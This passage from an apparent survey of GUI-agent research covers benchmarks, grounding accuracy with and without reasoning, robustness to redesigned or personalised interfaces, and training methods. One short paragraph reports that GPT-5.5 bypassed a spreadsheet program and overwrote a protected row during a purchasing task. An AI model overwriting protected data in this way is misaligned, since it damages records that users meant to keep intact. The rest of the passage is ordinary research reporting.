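With Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct fully completed 26.9% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, compared with 20.6% for the benchmark's own screenshot-based agent. The partial score rose from 54.8% to 61.6%, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. The gain in full completion is about seven tasks, and a gap that large would occur by chance between two unrelated runs about one time in four. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, full completion rose only from 77.3% to 78.4%.

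The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version, all using Opus 4.8 | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Without the final check | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| Without the checklist and condensed history | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| Main agent operates the screen itself | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| Code only, with no helpers or final check | 15.7% | 45.9% |
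| Benchmark's screenshot-based agent | 20.6% | 54.8% |

Code without the rest of the system did worse than screenshots, so access to the program's state is not enough by itself.

### Reasoning or observation

Yang and colleagues conclude that direct access to state has moved the agent's main bottleneck from perception to reasoning. They base this on an audit of the 79 tasks that StateAct did not fully complete. They attributed 38 to reasoning errors, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction, and 14 to faults in the saved result that the final check should have caught. Another 22 involved unclear instructions or things the model could not handle, such as audio, video and real-time events. They left five unclassified.

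Reasoning errors are hard to remove, even with a final check. The check examined 76 of the 79 imperfect results and approved 68 of them. It can detect a missing file, but when it works out a value from the same documents as the main agent, it tends to misinterpret them in the same way. It sent 28 tasks back for correction, and six of those were eventually completed in full.

But observation still matters a great deal on these long tasks, where a few steps that need good vision can apparently determine the outcome. When the researchers replaced the GUI agent with a smaller model of their own, StateAct's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 fell from 61.6% to 43.2%, although the main agent calls on the GUI agent in only 1.1% of its steps. On OSWorld-Verified, the same replacement lowered the score by less than a point.

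The audit's categories also overlap, because in a ReAct loop the agent's reasoning largely determines what it sees next. An agent that never thinks to open the chat window will miss a change to the budget and enter the wrong amount. The auditor may record this as a wrong value, but the agent entered it because it hadn't seen the change, and it hadn't seen the change because it didn't think to look.

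Access to state can even introduce errors. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 skipped the spreadsheet program, edited the file's underlying code, and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 worked closer to the visible interface and left the protected row alone, but it missed one of the approvals.

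## Finding the right control on an altered page

An agent has to hit the right control to carry out a plan or undo a mistake, and reasoning first sometimes makes it miss. In the phone experiments, reasoning lowered Gemini's accuracy at locating elements by up to 30 points, while its effect on Claude depended on the answer format. Several groups have trained small open models to find controls with and without thoughts, and one group has tested such models on pages after changing their appearance.

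### Training with and without thoughts

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G2*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 grounding examples. Earlier methods often rewarded only hits, so a click one pixel outside a button earned no more than a click on the far side of the screen. GUI-G2 gives partial credit. The model draws a box around the element it has chosen. If the centre of that box is $d_x$ and $d_y$ pixels away from the centre of the right element, which is $w$ pixels wide and $h$ high, one part of the reward is

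$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{d_x}{0.5\,w}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_y}{0.5\,h}\right)^2\right]\right).$$

One part of the reward falls as the centre of the model's box moves away from the centre of the button. For a button 100 pixels wide, the score is 1 when the box is centred on the button, 0.61 when it is centred on the left or right edge, and 0.14 when it is centred 50 pixels beyond that edge. The other part depends on how closely the box matches the button's size and position. On the 1,272 instructions of ScreenSpot-v2, the model trained with this reward reached 93.3%, compared with 87.4% for a model trained with a hit-or-miss reward.

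The model that scored 93.3% wrote no thoughts. Tang and colleagues also trained a version that reasoned first, which scored 88.7% and wrote 130 tokens per answer instead of 16. The 4.6-point gap is about 59 instructions, too many to attribute to chance in the choice of test items. But the prompts also described the task differently. They told the direct-answer model to outline the position that matched the instruction, while the reasoning model was asked for coordinates without being told what they were for. Training probably made up for most of this difference, though perhaps not all.

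An agent also has to decide what to do, and thoughts seem to help with that. In *UI-AGILE*, Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write no thoughts, short thoughts or long ones. Its grounding accuracy fell as the thoughts got longer. But on AndroidControl, where the model must also choose between actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling, the version without thoughts did much worse than the other two.

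Lian and colleagues recommend the short thoughts. On grounding examples, their model gets a full bonus for a thought of 120 to 200 characters, about one or two sentences, but only if it clicks the right element. The bonus falls smoothly to zero at 50 and 300 characters, so a thought of 250 characters gets half. For other actions, thoughts can be any length. This version located elements more accurately than the one with long thoughts, did about as well on AndroidControl, and trained in less time.

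Lu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *UI-R1*, removed the thoughts in two stages. The first stage uses a method called DAST, which gives each training example a length budget:

$$L_{\text{budget}} = p\,\bar{L} + (1-p)\,L_{\max}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of the model's attempts that are correct, $\bar{L}$ is the average length of the correct ones, and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length allowed. Suppose six of eight attempts are correct and average 80 tokens, and the maximum is 400. The budget is then $0.75 \times 80 + 0.25 \times 400 = 160$ tokens. A correct answer earns more reward the further its length falls below the budget, so the model learns to be brief where it usually succeeds. In the second stage, the model answers without writing out any reasoning first.

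| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Long thoughts, first version | 85.4% | 17.8% |
| Long thoughts, second version | 85.7% | 29.8% |
| Short thoughts (DAST) | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| No thoughts | 86.4% | 32.1% |
| No thoughts, then DAST | 87.7% | 31.6% |
| DAST, then no thoughts | 89.5% | 33.5% |

ScreenSpot-Pro uses full-size screenshots of professional software, so its targets are much harder to find. Scores on that test rose from 17.8% to 33.5%, but the first version trained on only 136 examples and the final one on about 2,000, so the rise is not a fair measure of the effect of dropping thoughts. The second version with long thoughts seems a better comparison. Training without thoughts scored 0.7 points higher than that version on one test and 2.3 points higher on the other, and either gain could be due to chance.

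Most of the improvement on ScreenSpot-v2 came from writing thoughts first and dropping them later. The model may have learned something from its thoughts that it could use without writing them, as also seemed to happen with OpenCUA. The reverse order worked less well. The model that followed it never went back to writing thoughts, although its second stage allowed them.

Thoughts don't always harm grounding. Before any of this training, Lu and colleagues found that asking the base model to reason improved its results on the original ScreenSpot by about 6%. After reinforcement learning, GUI-Libra was about equally accurate with or without reasoning. The effect evidently depends on how the model was trained.

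### Why a thought might spoil a click

Tang and colleagues suggest that the words of a thought compete with the image for the model's attention. They call this likely but did not test it. One test would be to replace the thought with filler of the same length and see whether accuracy still falls. Lu and colleagues conclude that grounding is too simple to need reasoning, which would explain why thoughts don't help but not why they reduce accuracy.

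Another possible explanation is that a long thought outweighs the position tokens during training. In GUI-Libra, giving the action extra weight narrowed the gap between clicking with and without a thought only from 4.2 points to 3.4, so this imbalance seems to account for only a small part of the harm.

Reasoning may also make a model's choices more varied. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, models chose actions repeatedly, in some runs with a new thought each time and in others with one fixed thought. The content of the thought strongly affected the choice, and choices varied more with reasoning than with direct answers. This could be why reasoning helped at unreliable steps and did harm at reliable ones. The experiment covered all kinds of phone actions, so it doesn't show how much of the harm to grounding comes from this variation.

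### Altering the page and the instruction

Each of these grounding tests pairs a fixed screenshot with a fixed instruction. A model that has learned where search boxes usually appear can do well even if it can't recognise one that has moved. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) varies the page and the instruction separately to see which changes cause mistakes.

The test uses 390 steps from Mind2Web, with the saved pages opened in a browser. Each page also has three altered versions, one with a new visual style and a different order of buttons, one at 70% zoom, and one with smaller text. People reviewed every step and kept it only if the target was correct, visible and unambiguous in all four versions.

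Each step also has two instructions. A direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". A spatial instruction identifies the target by its position relative to the nearest other control, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". An agent often has to work out such relations, as in the comment-email task, where the box to clear had no label of its own.

The researchers tested three related models, each with 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL is a general model, UI-TARS-1.5 is a version of it trained to operate interfaces, and GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 after further reinforcement learning on clicking. Each model saw one screenshot and one instruction, with reasoning on or off. A click counted as correct if it landed on the target.

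### How often the answers flip

Every altered page is paired with an unaltered one, so the researchers could compare the two answers to the same step. The table shows this comparison for GTA1 on spatial instructions, using counts calculated from the published percentages. It covers 780 pairs, 390 with reasoning and 390 without.

| Result on the unaltered page, then on the altered one | 70% zoom | New style |
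|---|---|---|
| Right, then wrong | 115 | 83 |
| Wrong, then right | 53 | 85 |
| Same result both times | 612 | 612 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose result changed, and the net loss is the drop in accuracy. For zoom they are

$$\frac{115+53}{780} = 21.5\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{115-53}{780} = 7.9\text{ points}.$$

The new style has the same flip rate but causes no net loss, because it corrected about as many of GTA1's answers as it made wrong. Average accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much the restyling changed individual answers.

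The pattern holds across all three models and both kinds of instruction. Zoom flipped 15.5% of the answers, but the net loss was 5.2 points, which was statistically significant in nine of 12 comparisons. The new styles flipped 14.9%, with a net loss of 1.2 points that was significant in one comparison. Smaller text flipped 10.7%, with a net loss of 0.7 points that was not significant in any.

Flips don't necessarily mean a model is sensitive to design. *MVP* (2025) added a border of only 28 pixels to the screenshots in ScreenSpot-Pro, and GTA1's click moved by 193 pixels on average. GTA1 was right 49.8% of the time on one try, and at least one of its two answers was right 57.5% of the time. If it was equally accurate with and without the border, one answer was right and the other wrong on about 15% of items, the same rate as after a complete restyling, though on a harder test.

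Some of the flips may also be random. Wang and colleagues give two sets of results for the same UI-TARS-1.5 model. Zoom flipped 13.1% of its direct answers in one set and 11.8% in the other. They don't report how often an answer changes when the page stays the same, which would give a baseline for the flip rates.

### What zoom does

Wang and colleagues believe that the models memorise where elements usually appear, and in some failures the click did land where the target had been before the zoom. In another failure, described in a separate account of the tests, UI-TARS-1.5 clicked the correct "View Deal" button for a flight when the page was at normal size, but clicked one in an advertisement after the zoom.

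Smaller targets could also explain part of the loss. At 70% zoom, a button covers about half its original area. Lian and colleagues found that a target's size relative to the screenshot matters a great deal. When they cropped the ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots to 1024 × 1024 pixels around the target, another model, UGround, improved from 31.6% to 56.0%. Testing at 130% zoom would help separate the two explanations, because memorised positions would still be wrong but the targets would be easier to hit.

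The researchers trained UI-TARS-1.5 further on 6,500 and then about 25,000 examples from altered pages, but on average it got slightly worse, and zoom still lowered its score by five to six points. They adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, however, so more thorough training might still work.

### Spatial instructions

Replacing a target's name with its position lowered scores far more than any change to the page did. The scores below are averages of the results with reasoning on and off.

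| Model | Direct, unaltered | Spatial, unaltered | Direct, 70% zoom | Spatial, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | 35.0% | 84.9% | 29.6% |
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 57.8% |

On unaltered pages, spatial instructions lowered scores by 27 to 56 points. UI-TARS-1.5 did worse on them than the general model it came from, despite much more training on interfaces, while GTA1 did best. Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with a reward for correct clicks teaches spatial relations better than imitation does. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their training data.

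Larger models have similar trouble. The strongest commercial models were right only 24% to 31% of the time on the screenshots in *GUI-Primitives* (2026), another test of spatial relations.

### The three models with reasoning on and off

Most of the scores in the next table follow from the averages and test statistics that Wang and colleagues report. They are for unaltered pages, and the Qwen figures are approximate.

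| Model | Direct, off | Direct, on | Spatial, off | Spatial, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | about 87% | about 87% | about 43% | about 47% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 92.8% | 89.2% | 29.5% | 40.5% |
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 92.8% | 68.5% | 63.1% |

Reasoning had the clearest effect on UI-TARS-1.5, which got 43 more of the 390 spatial instructions right when it reasoned, a gain that would be very unlikely by chance. It got 14 fewer direct instructions right, which could be chance but fits the results from GUI-G2 and UI-AGILE. Both changes fit the idea that reasoning makes a model's choices more varied, since accuracy fell where the model was already reliable and rose where it was usually wrong.

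In one failure, the instruction was to click an image labelled "Verizon". The model wrote that the image was "located at the bottom" of the product details, then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen.

Wang and colleagues write that reasoning harmed GTA1 in all conditions, but their figures show the same score with and without reasoning on direct instructions and unaltered pages. On spatial instructions, GTA1 got 21 fewer answers right out of 390 with reasoning. Chance would produce such a gap between two unrelated samples of that size about one time in nine. A matched comparison of the two modes would be more sensitive, but the paper uses matched tests only for the changes to the page.

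The loss may also come from the prompt. GTA1 was trained to output only coordinates, but the researchers gave it a reasoning prompt adapted from UI-TARS-1.5, which required a format it had not been trained to use. They did not determine whether the reinforcement learning or the coordinate-only format caused the loss. A fair test would first train GTA1 with reasoning, as its developers did with a separate phone model.

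Wang and colleagues take the other two models' improvement as a sign that the image contains enough information to work out spatial relations, but that the models can't extract it without reasoning. *GUI-Primitives* instead concludes that the fault lies closer to perception than to reasoning. In its tests, reasoning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by only 0.5 points, which could easily be due to chance, because the model already named the right relation in its thought but then gave the wrong coordinates.

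GUI-Perturbed also reports failures of this kind. Asked for the link to the left of "Side effects", one model correctly named "Interactions" in its thought but clicked a link on the right.

### Reasoning on a zoomed page

Reasoning can improve a model's accuracy on an altered page without reducing the accuracy it loses to the alteration. On spatial instructions, reasoning raised UI-TARS-1.5's accuracy by 11 points on unaltered pages and by about nine points at 70% zoom, from about 25% to 34.3%. Zoom therefore lowered accuracy at least as much with reasoning as without it. Zoom also lowered the model's accuracy on direct instructions, both with and without reasoning.

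This evidence comes from three small models in one family, tested only on web pages. It may not apply to desktop or phone software, or to stronger models that have learned to reason in other ways.

The test is also static and ends with the first click, so a model gets no chance to recover. If an agent in a ReAct loop clicked the "View Deal" advertisement, it would next see the advertiser's page and could either go back or mistake that page for the right one.

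Letting a model look again before it clicks helps. *Chain-of-Ground* (2025) describes a method that feeds a model's earlier guesses back to it for correction, and this was more accurate than answering once. Lian and colleagues split each screenshot into four overlapping parts, had their 7-billion-parameter model propose a target in each, and used another model to choose among the four. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 44.0% to 48.7%. At least one of the four proposals was right 59.2% of the time, so in about 10% of cases the second model chose a wrong target when a right one was available.

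In these methods the model looks again at the same screenshot, but an agent that has clicked gets a new one, which may show that it missed the right control. Testing whether the agent notices its mistake requires altered pages that respond to clicks.

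## The same website in six designs

On a working website, an agent that misses a control in an unfamiliar design can look again on the next page. Ishmam and Marino (2026) built three working sites for *TimeWarp*: an encyclopedia modelled on Wikipedia, a news archive modelled on BBC News, and a shop adapted from WebShop. Each site has six versions with the same content. The first five imitate designs from about 2000 to 2025, and the sixth is a minimal layout not tied to any era. The researchers wrote 231 goals, 50 of which need more than one site. An agent can attempt each goal in all six versions, which makes 1,386 tasks.

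Real sites change in similar ways. *SKILL.nb* (2026) compares three releases of GitLab. In the oldest, a user opens a project's history by clicking the number of commits. The two newer releases have a History button, but in different places. TimeWarp's versions include both what *MAGNET* (2026) calls "appearance drift", a change in how controls look, and "workflow drift", a change in the steps a task requires.

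### One goal in two designs

One goal is to find out whether biophysics appears as a branch or related page in the Biology article, the Physics article, both or neither. The answer is Biology only. The table compares the work involved in two versions of the encyclopedia, based on the features that Ishmam and Marino describe.

| Part of the task | Version 1, in the style of 2001 | Version 6, minimal |
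|---|---|---|
| Find the search box | Scroll to the bottom of the page | Use the bar at the top |
| Open the Biology article | Type its exact title | Type part of the title and pick a suggestion |
| Find the branches and related pages | Scroll through a long page with no table of contents | Jump to the section from the table of contents |
| Open the Physics article | Scroll to the bottom again and type the exact title | Use the bar at the top again |
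| Answer | "Biology" | "Biology" |

Newer designs can also add steps. In version 5 of the news site, the agent has to click an icon before a search box appears. The shop's first three versions put product details on separate pages, while the next two put them in tabs on the same page.

People completed 97.1% of the goals in every version. The identical rates are less striking because people attempted most goals in one randomly chosen version and retried only the failed and harder ones in all six. Still, the redesigns evidently gave them little trouble.

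### Reading text and reading images

The published percentages correspond to 103 test goals attempted three times each, or 309 runs per version. The other 128 goals were for training. The table gives success rates for two vision-language models that had not been trained on these sites.

| Model and observation | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
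| Qwen3-VL-8B, numbered screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, accessibility tree | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, numbered screenshot | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |

With around 300 runs per score, chance alone could easily produce a spread of six points among six equally difficult versions. The spreads for agents reading the accessibility tree, 8.1 and 6.5 points, are not much larger. Qwen's spread with numbered screenshots is 18.8 points, so the design clearly affected its scores.

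Ishmam and Marino attribute this to how much each kind of observation changes between designs. A redesign can transform a page's appearance while leaving most of its text and structure alone. The average encyclopedia page, for example, takes between 21,837 and 24,663 tokens as an accessibility tree, depending on the version. The tree also includes parts of the page that are off the screen, so an agent can find a search box at the bottom without scrolling. In version 1, several models, especially those using images, never found that box and kept clicking things that did nothing.

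The evidence that vision makes agents more vulnerable comes mainly from the Qwen models. Gemma's spread with numbered screenshots was 7.4 points, about the same as with text. The results with plain screenshots are weak evidence either way, because Qwen never got above 1.3% with them. The agents had to name each element by its identifier, which plain screenshots don't show. The goals also suit text-based agents, since only 59 of the 231 require or benefit from seeing the page.

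Longer reasoning helped one model and hurt another. The Thinking version of Qwen-3 4B, which reads only text, completed 28.8% of tasks from the accessibility tree, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary version. But the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than the ordinary one, completing 12.8% of tasks rather than 23.0% from the tree, and 4.8% rather than 11.9% from numbered screenshots. In one run, this Thinking version wrote more than 8,000 tokens about which element was the right search result and hit the output limit before choosing an action.

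### Training on one design

Text-based agents performed fairly consistently across versions of the site until the researchers trained them on only one. The next table shows how Qwen-3 4B, reading the accessibility tree, performed after training on a stronger agent's successful runs on different sets of versions.

| Versions in the training data | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
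| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| v1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| v5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| v1 to v5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| All six | 39.8 | 35.6 | 40.8 | 36.6 | 34.9 | 38.5 |

The agent trained on version 1 got worse as the designs became more modern. On version 5, it completed about half as many tasks as it had before training. It had presumably learned habits that work only on the old pages, such as scrolling down to search, though the experiment doesn't show which habits caused the drop. Even on version 1, training raised its score by only one point.

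Outdated records can cause the same trouble without any training. In *REBASE* (2026), agents that consulted their experience of an app from before an update had a success rate 10.1 points lower than with no experience, whereas experience from the updated app raised it by 45.6 points. In 62.2% of executions, the agent could still carry out the steps that the update had broken, so it continued for about three more steps before noticing a problem.

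Ishmam and Marino give a mathematical reason to train on several versions. Suppose the training versions are a random sample of the designs an agent might meet. Let $k$ be the number of versions and $M$ the number of recorded steps from each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss on a new version exceeds the training loss by no more than

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2kM}} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

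Here $B$ is the largest possible loss on one step and $|\Theta|$ is the number of models that training could produce. More recordings of the same design reduce only the first term. Going from one design to five cuts the second term by 55%. The formula indicates only the direction of the effect, because its constants are far too large to predict a score and real designs come in sequence rather than at random.

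### A plan that fits every version

Recording a person doing every task in every version would be slow. The researchers instead collected one plan per goal and had a stronger model, the teacher, do the rest:

1. Three commercial models draft a plan from the goal and its correct answer.
2. A person edits the plan and adds checkpoints. A step such as "Type 'Biology' in the search box and press Enter" works wherever the box is.
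3. The teacher, GPT-5, follows the plan in each of the six versions. At every step it reads the accessibility tree, then writes its thinking, an updated plan, a note of what to remember, and an action.
4. A program or a judging model checks the final answer, and the researchers discard failed runs.
5. The student, a smaller model, trains on the remaining runs and learns to produce all four parts of the teacher's response.

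This resembles plan-and-execute, except that the teacher can revise its plan after each page. Editing took 27 seconds per goal, compared with almost two minutes for recording by hand. The teacher succeeded in 757 of 768 runs. In a small trial without human editing, it succeeded 60% to 70% of the time.

The high success rate needs careful interpretation. The example plan for the biophysics goal ends by telling the teacher to answer "Biology", so a correct answer doesn't prove that the teacher read the page properly. The teacher's thoughts may also justify a conclusion it had already reached, like the thoughts that other models wrote for recorded clicks in the UI-TARS training data.

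The last step is the main change to the training itself. Let $h$ be the task and history, $c$ the thinking text, $p$ the plan, $m$ the memory note and $a$ the action. Ordinary imitation minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actions}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\big],$$

while TimeWarp's method minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c, p, m, a \mid h)\big].$$

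The student therefore learns to write what the teacher wrote before each action as well as the action itself.

### What the reasoning text adds

The following table gives average success across all six versions.

| Training | Qwen-3 4B | Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 28.8% | 0.7% |
| Actions only, version 6 | 19.5% | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Actions only, six versions | 18.5% | 12.6% | 0.3% |
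| Actions and thinking, six versions | 27.4% | 23.7% | 23.6% |
| Full response, six versions | 37.7% | 27.4% | 27.0% |

All the trained agents learned from the same teacher, so better demonstrations can't explain the differences between the last three rows. For Qwen-3 4B, adding the teacher's thinking added about nine points, and including its plans and memory notes added another ten. For Llama, nearly the whole gain came from the thinking text. Part of these gains may come from the format, because the test prompt asks for all four parts and an agent trained only on actions has not practised writing all four.

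Training on extra versions of the website did not help Qwen-3 4B when it learned only actions, and training on the full response barely helped when the data came from a single version. The agent improved substantially only when it learned the full response from multiple versions. But six versions also supply six times as many runs, and the researchers did not train an agent on the same number of runs from one version, so the benefit could come from variety, quantity or both.

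No form of training improved the Thinking model. Training it to imitate the teacher made its thoughts tidier, but may have replaced a way of reasoning that worked better for it.

To compare the kinds of text, Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B on every combination of them and tested it on version 6.

| Text learned with the actions | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Thinking | 25.9% |
| Memory | 25.2% |
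| Plan | 29.5% |
| Thinking and memory | 30.7% |
| Thinking and plan | 32.4% |
| Memory and plan | 35.9% |
| All three | 38.5% |

Averaged over the four possible comparisons, adding plans raised success by 7.8 points, memory notes by 4.8 and thinking by 3.4. The text helped most with goals that span several sites, where success rose from 21.7% to 49.3%, and least on the news site, where it rose from 42.4% to 47.0%. This makes sense if plans and notes mainly help the agent carry information from one page to another.

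The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. In the main results, the agent trained on six versions scored 16.5% on version 6 with actions only and 32.7% with thinking added. In the table above, those scores are 23.3% and 25.9%. Adding thinking therefore raised the score by about 16 points in one pair of training runs and about three in the other. It is more certain that the full method ranks first, since it did so in both sets of results.

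The agents' actions also didn't always match their written reasoning. When one agent was asked how many articles about Morocco appeared in 2009, it wrote in both its thinking and its memory note that there was one, then answered "Two". Ishmam and Marino report that training made such mismatches less common but didn't eliminate them.

The effect of human editing is harder to judge. It let the teacher complete more runs, but nobody trained a student on runs from unedited plans. Keeping the teacher's failed runs made almost no difference to the students, but only 11 of the 768 runs had failed, so this is little evidence of how students would cope with worse data.

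### Designs and apps the agent has not seen

After training on versions 1 to 5, Qwen-3 4B completed 29.7% of tasks on the unseen version 6, compared with 23.0% before training and 38.5% when training included version 6. Leaving version 6 out also lowered scores on the other five versions by an average of 6.3 points, so most of the 8.8-point loss on version 6 has little to do with it being new. Llama also transferred well, reaching 26.2% on version 6. But version 6 has a deliberately simple layout, so it may be easier to adapt to than a real site's next redesign.

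Training also made the results more consistent. Qwen-3 4B originally solved 75% of the goals in at least one version but failed them in another, and training lowered this to 64%. The first figure does not by itself show that the designs caused the failures. An agent with the same 20.4% chance at every goal in every version, counting one attempt per version, would give

$$1 - 0.796^6 - 0.204^6 \approx 75\%.$$

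For the trained agent's success rate of 37.7%, the same calculation gives 94%. The actual figure was well below that, at 64%, so the agent's successes were concentrated on the same goals across versions.

Training an agent on one design after another worked poorly. An agent trained on version 6 and then on version 1 got worse at version 6, probably because it forgot some of what it had learned. Developers who update an agent after each redesign may need to keep older versions in the training data.

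Ishmam and Marino tested only open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Tran, Koh and colleagues found a similar problem in stronger models in *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026). They kept a phone task the same and changed the app, for example asking for a 6 p.m. alarm in several clock apps. Eleven agents completed an average of 38.7% of tasks in the apps from AndroidWorld and 27.3% in new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate fell by 29 points on the tasks inherited from AndroidWorld. Some of the new apps may be harder to use, so the gap may not be due to unfamiliarity alone.

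Tran and colleagues also gave five of the smaller, locally run agents a list of subgoals that would fit any app. Success rose by 3.2 points in five categories of app and fell by 3.5 points in the other five. GPT-5 gained far more from a general plan in TimeWarp, but it was a stronger model, people had edited the plan, and the plan could contain the answer. A general plan lists steps without showing where the controls are, so an agent that can't find controls in a new app gains little from it.

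### The same app for different people

Two people using the same version of an app can see different screens. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) varied the appearance and content of six simple apps, using dark themes, awkward fonts, longer descriptions and German text. The tasks needed only a few steps, such as adding milk to a to-do list, but the average success rate of one small model, Kimi-VL-3B, was 63% in one variant and 4% in another.

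In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) studied differences that come from a user's history. Their program takes an invented user's interests, ranks the posts, songs or places an app could show by how well they match those interests, and fills the app's lists with the best matches, leaving the menus and buttons the same. For example, a gardener and a football fan see different posts in the same Reddit app.

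The test uses ten such users and three tasks in each of ten simulated phone apps. Each task comes in four forms, which vary the target and the instruction. The target is either common (the same item for every user) or personal (an item from that user's own content). The instruction either gives the target's visible label or describes it indirectly, for example as "a gardening post seeking flower ideas". This makes 120 tasks per user and 1,200 in total.

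Park and colleagues also divided each task into subgoals and scored the ones the agent reached. Some subgoals take place on screens that look the same for everyone, and others on screens that vary by user.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed for all ten users | Subgoals on shared screens | Subgoals on user-dependent screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 48.5% | 22.5% | 79.7% | 65.4% |
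| Qwen3-VL-30B | 47.6% | 19.2% | 79.3% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.5% | 22.5% | 74.6% | 67.6% |
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 53.7% | 21.7% | 85.3% | 69.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53.4% | 25.8% | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 49.5% | 16.7% | 77.4% | 69.1% |

The agents completed about half the tasks, but only about a fifth of the 120 task forms worked for every user. Average success per user ranged from 43.8% to 53.1%. For common targets, where the instructions were identical, the range was 6.9 points, which could easily be chance. The low share of task forms that worked for everyone is more informative than the gap between users' averages.

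All six agents did worse on user-dependent screens, by about 12 points on average. Personalization may be the cause, but the subgoals on these screens may also be harder, because they usually require picking an item from a list of about 20, while a subgoal on a shared screen is often just opening a menu. A list with content that doesn't depend on the user would have been a useful control.

On user-dependent screens, all six agents achieved a smaller share of subgoals when the target was personal than when it was common. For personal targets, the gap between shared and user-dependent screens widened from about 12 points to 14.4. Personal targets tend to appear among similar items because the program selected them all to suit the same interests. In one failure, an agent looking for a named Reddit post opened one with a similar title instead of scrolling further. In another, the right video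 was already on screen, but the agent picked a different one from the same list.

### Training across users

Park and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to handle these differences. They first had it imitate correct demonstrations, then used a form of reinforcement learning that compares users. The agent attempts a task four times, twice for each of two users. For attempt $j$ and subgoal $k$, the reward $r_{jk}$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Only the set $P$ of subgoals on user-dependent screens counts, and the advantage of each attempt is

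$$A_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{k \in P,\ \sigma_k > 0} \frac{r_{jk}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation over the four attempts. Suppose there are two such subgoals. The agent achieves the first in both attempts for one user and neither for the other, and achieves the second every time. The successful attempts get an advantage of 0.5 and the others −0.5. The second subgoal contributes nothing, because there is no difference to learn from.

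| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Tasks completed | Completed for all ten users | Subgoals on user-dependent screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 22.5% | 67.6% |
| After imitation | 55.1% | 20.0% | 71.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 27.5% | 77.7% |

Imitation learning raised overall success but not the share of tasks that worked for everyone. The demonstrations used only direct instructions, while reinforcement learning included indirect ones, so practice with indirect wording might seem to explain the later gain.

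A further experiment makes that unlikely. With the same number of attempts, an agent trained on eight users scored 8.6 points higher than one trained on a single user. The single-user agent therefore completed about 55.9% of tasks, barely more than after imitation, despite practising the same mix of instructions. TimeWarp lacks this control, which varies the range of interfaces while keeping the amount of practice fixed.

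The eight training users were separate from the ten test users, but the tasks were not entirely new. Park and colleagues chose the practice tasks by looking at where earlier agents had succeeded for some test users and failed for others, so they call the study exploratory. It shows that agents improved for new users on familiar tasks in familiar apps, but not that they can cope with a redesigned app.

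## Pop-ups, delays and misleading controls

Some interface changes, such as a redesign or a personalised list, last for the whole task, while others come and go as the agent works. A cookie banner can cover the page, a phone call can take over the screen, or a slow connection can leave a button unresponsive for a few seconds.

A fair test has to disturb the agent without making the task impossible. *ENVS* (2026), which adds notifications, dialogs and shifting windows to OSWorld, sets three rules for this. The disturbance must not type or click in windows it didn't open, it must not touch files that the scoring script checks, and the agent must be able to recover with a few ordinary actions.

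### RealGUINoise

In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 207 tasks with 42 kinds of disturbance. For the 172 web tasks, they saved working copies of pages from sites such as Google, Amazon and the BBC, then added scripts that create the disturbances. For the 35 phone tasks, they changed the source code of five Android apps. Each task has a clean and a disturbed version, with the same instruction and correct result.

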